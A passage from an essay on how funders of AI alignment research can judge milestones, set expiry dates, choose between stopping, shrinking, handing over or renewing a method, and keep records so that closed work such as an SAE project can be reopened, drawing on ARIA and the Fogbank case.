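The obvious remedy is an outside grader, like the judge in the invented note on SAEs. ARIA's red team comes close, since it gains nothing when the builders' software survives. But in a small field the qualified people are often rivals or friends of the team, and a company may refuse to give them access to unreleased models. Outside graders may also be more sceptical of unusual ideas than the evidence warrants.

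The people who grade a milestone do not have to be the ones who make the funding decision. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney studied how ARPA-E chooses projects. Its directors tended to fund proposals on which the expert reviewers disagreed, and the agency saw no significant loss in short-term performance. A panel that averaged opinions would have rejected some of those proposals. An alignment funder could therefore let outsiders score the test and leave the decision to one named person, who would have to publish a reason for overruling the score.

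Forecasts made before work begins can show that a threshold is too easy. If outsiders who doubt a method still give it a 90% chance of passing, the funder will learn almost nothing from a pass and should ask for a harder test. Forecasts also make it harder for either side to claim afterwards that it knew the result all along. Their main harm is that a low forecast can drive researchers away and so cause the failure it predicted. Supporters may also inflate their forecasts if the funder uses them to set budgets. A funder can reduce both problems by keeping forecasts sealed until after the test.

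The expiry date is the strongest remedy, because escalation is easiest when continuing takes no decision. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people put less money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets beforehand, which suggests that a threshold can help even when the judge has a stake in the project. But an expiry date can end work on a good method because a reviewer is busy or a supporter writes badly. Staff start looking for other jobs months before the date, and people who fear it may choose safe projects, as in Ederer and Manso's experiment. To limit these harms, the funder could decide on renewal three months before the date and pay for a short wind-down.

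### Stop, shrink, hand over or renew

At expiry, the funder has more choices than continuing or stopping.

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The method failed an informative test, or something cheaper now does the job | The people who understand it leave |
| Shrink to a maintenance team | Other work uses its tools, or someone may soon reopen it | The small team lasts for years without a test |
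| Hand over | Another group has a use for it or better means of testing it | The new owner has no budget for upkeep |
| Renew against a higher bar | New evidence makes success more likely than it was at expiry | Supporters retry until they pass by luck |

A maintenance team is worth paying for if the savings it is expected to bring when work restarts exceed its cost. Suppose it costs a tenth of the full team's yearly budget and would save half a year's budget on a restart. It then breaks even if there is a 20% chance each year that the funder will reopen the method. If the chance is lower, the funder should stop paying for the team and rely on good records. The maintenance team also needs its own expiry date.

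Handing over a project's responsibilities takes time to arrange. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning team was also due to take over maintenance of the programme's software in 2027. In May 2026 Ammann listed the long-term upkeep of the tools, including documentation and a community of contributors, among her open questions. Before closing a project, a funder should list what other teams expect from it.

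Renewal needs a stricter test because a method is less likely to work at its expiry date than it was at the start. By expiry, the example method's chance of working has fallen to 0.1. Passing the hard milestone raises it to 0.31, which justifies 2.8 more years, while passing the easy one raises it only to 0.13, which justifies about seven months.

Repeated attempts weaken any test. A method that can't work has a 20% chance of passing the hard milestone once, but a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. So the funder should count the failures too. On the hard milestone, a failure and a later pass cancel out, which leaves the funder as confident in the method as before the two attempts.

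### Closing a method so that someone can reopen it

When a team disperses, its members take unwritten knowledge with them. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more Fogbank, a classified material, to refurbish nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of its 1980s process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, early new batches failed partly because the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have recorded its importance.

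An alignment team can guard against this by testing its records before the team leaves. Someone who has never worked on the method, or an AI agent, tries to reproduce its best result and its most important failure from the files alone. For an SAE project, those files would include the trained SAEs, the code and exact settings, the activations or the means to regenerate them, the prompts and baselines from the final test, and a list of the changes that didn't work, which researchers seldom publish.

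The funder should also record why it closed the method, because the reason determines what would justify reopening it. If the method failed its test, the funder should ask for an outside group's success on a comparable task, or for evidence that someone has found and removed the cause of the failure. If the funder closed the method because it seemed unnecessary, as ARIA did, it should reopen the method if the expected substitute doesn't arrive. ARIA could have listed the capabilities it expected ordinary AI to supply and set a date to check for them. If the money or the leaders went elsewhere, as with Superalignment, the funder should record that nobody tested the method. Otherwise a later funder who counts past cases may score it as a failure and set the next method's starting probability too low.

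Open records of this kind also make it easier to stop a project. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Don't Let Fear of Failure Stifle American Energy Innovation*, an article about US energy demonstration projects, advised the government to explain publicly why it ends projects and to define the criteria for advancing to each stage, partly to build political support for projects that may fail. ARIA has kept its call online, marked as cancelled, next to the original thesis, so anyone can read what the £18m was meant to fund.
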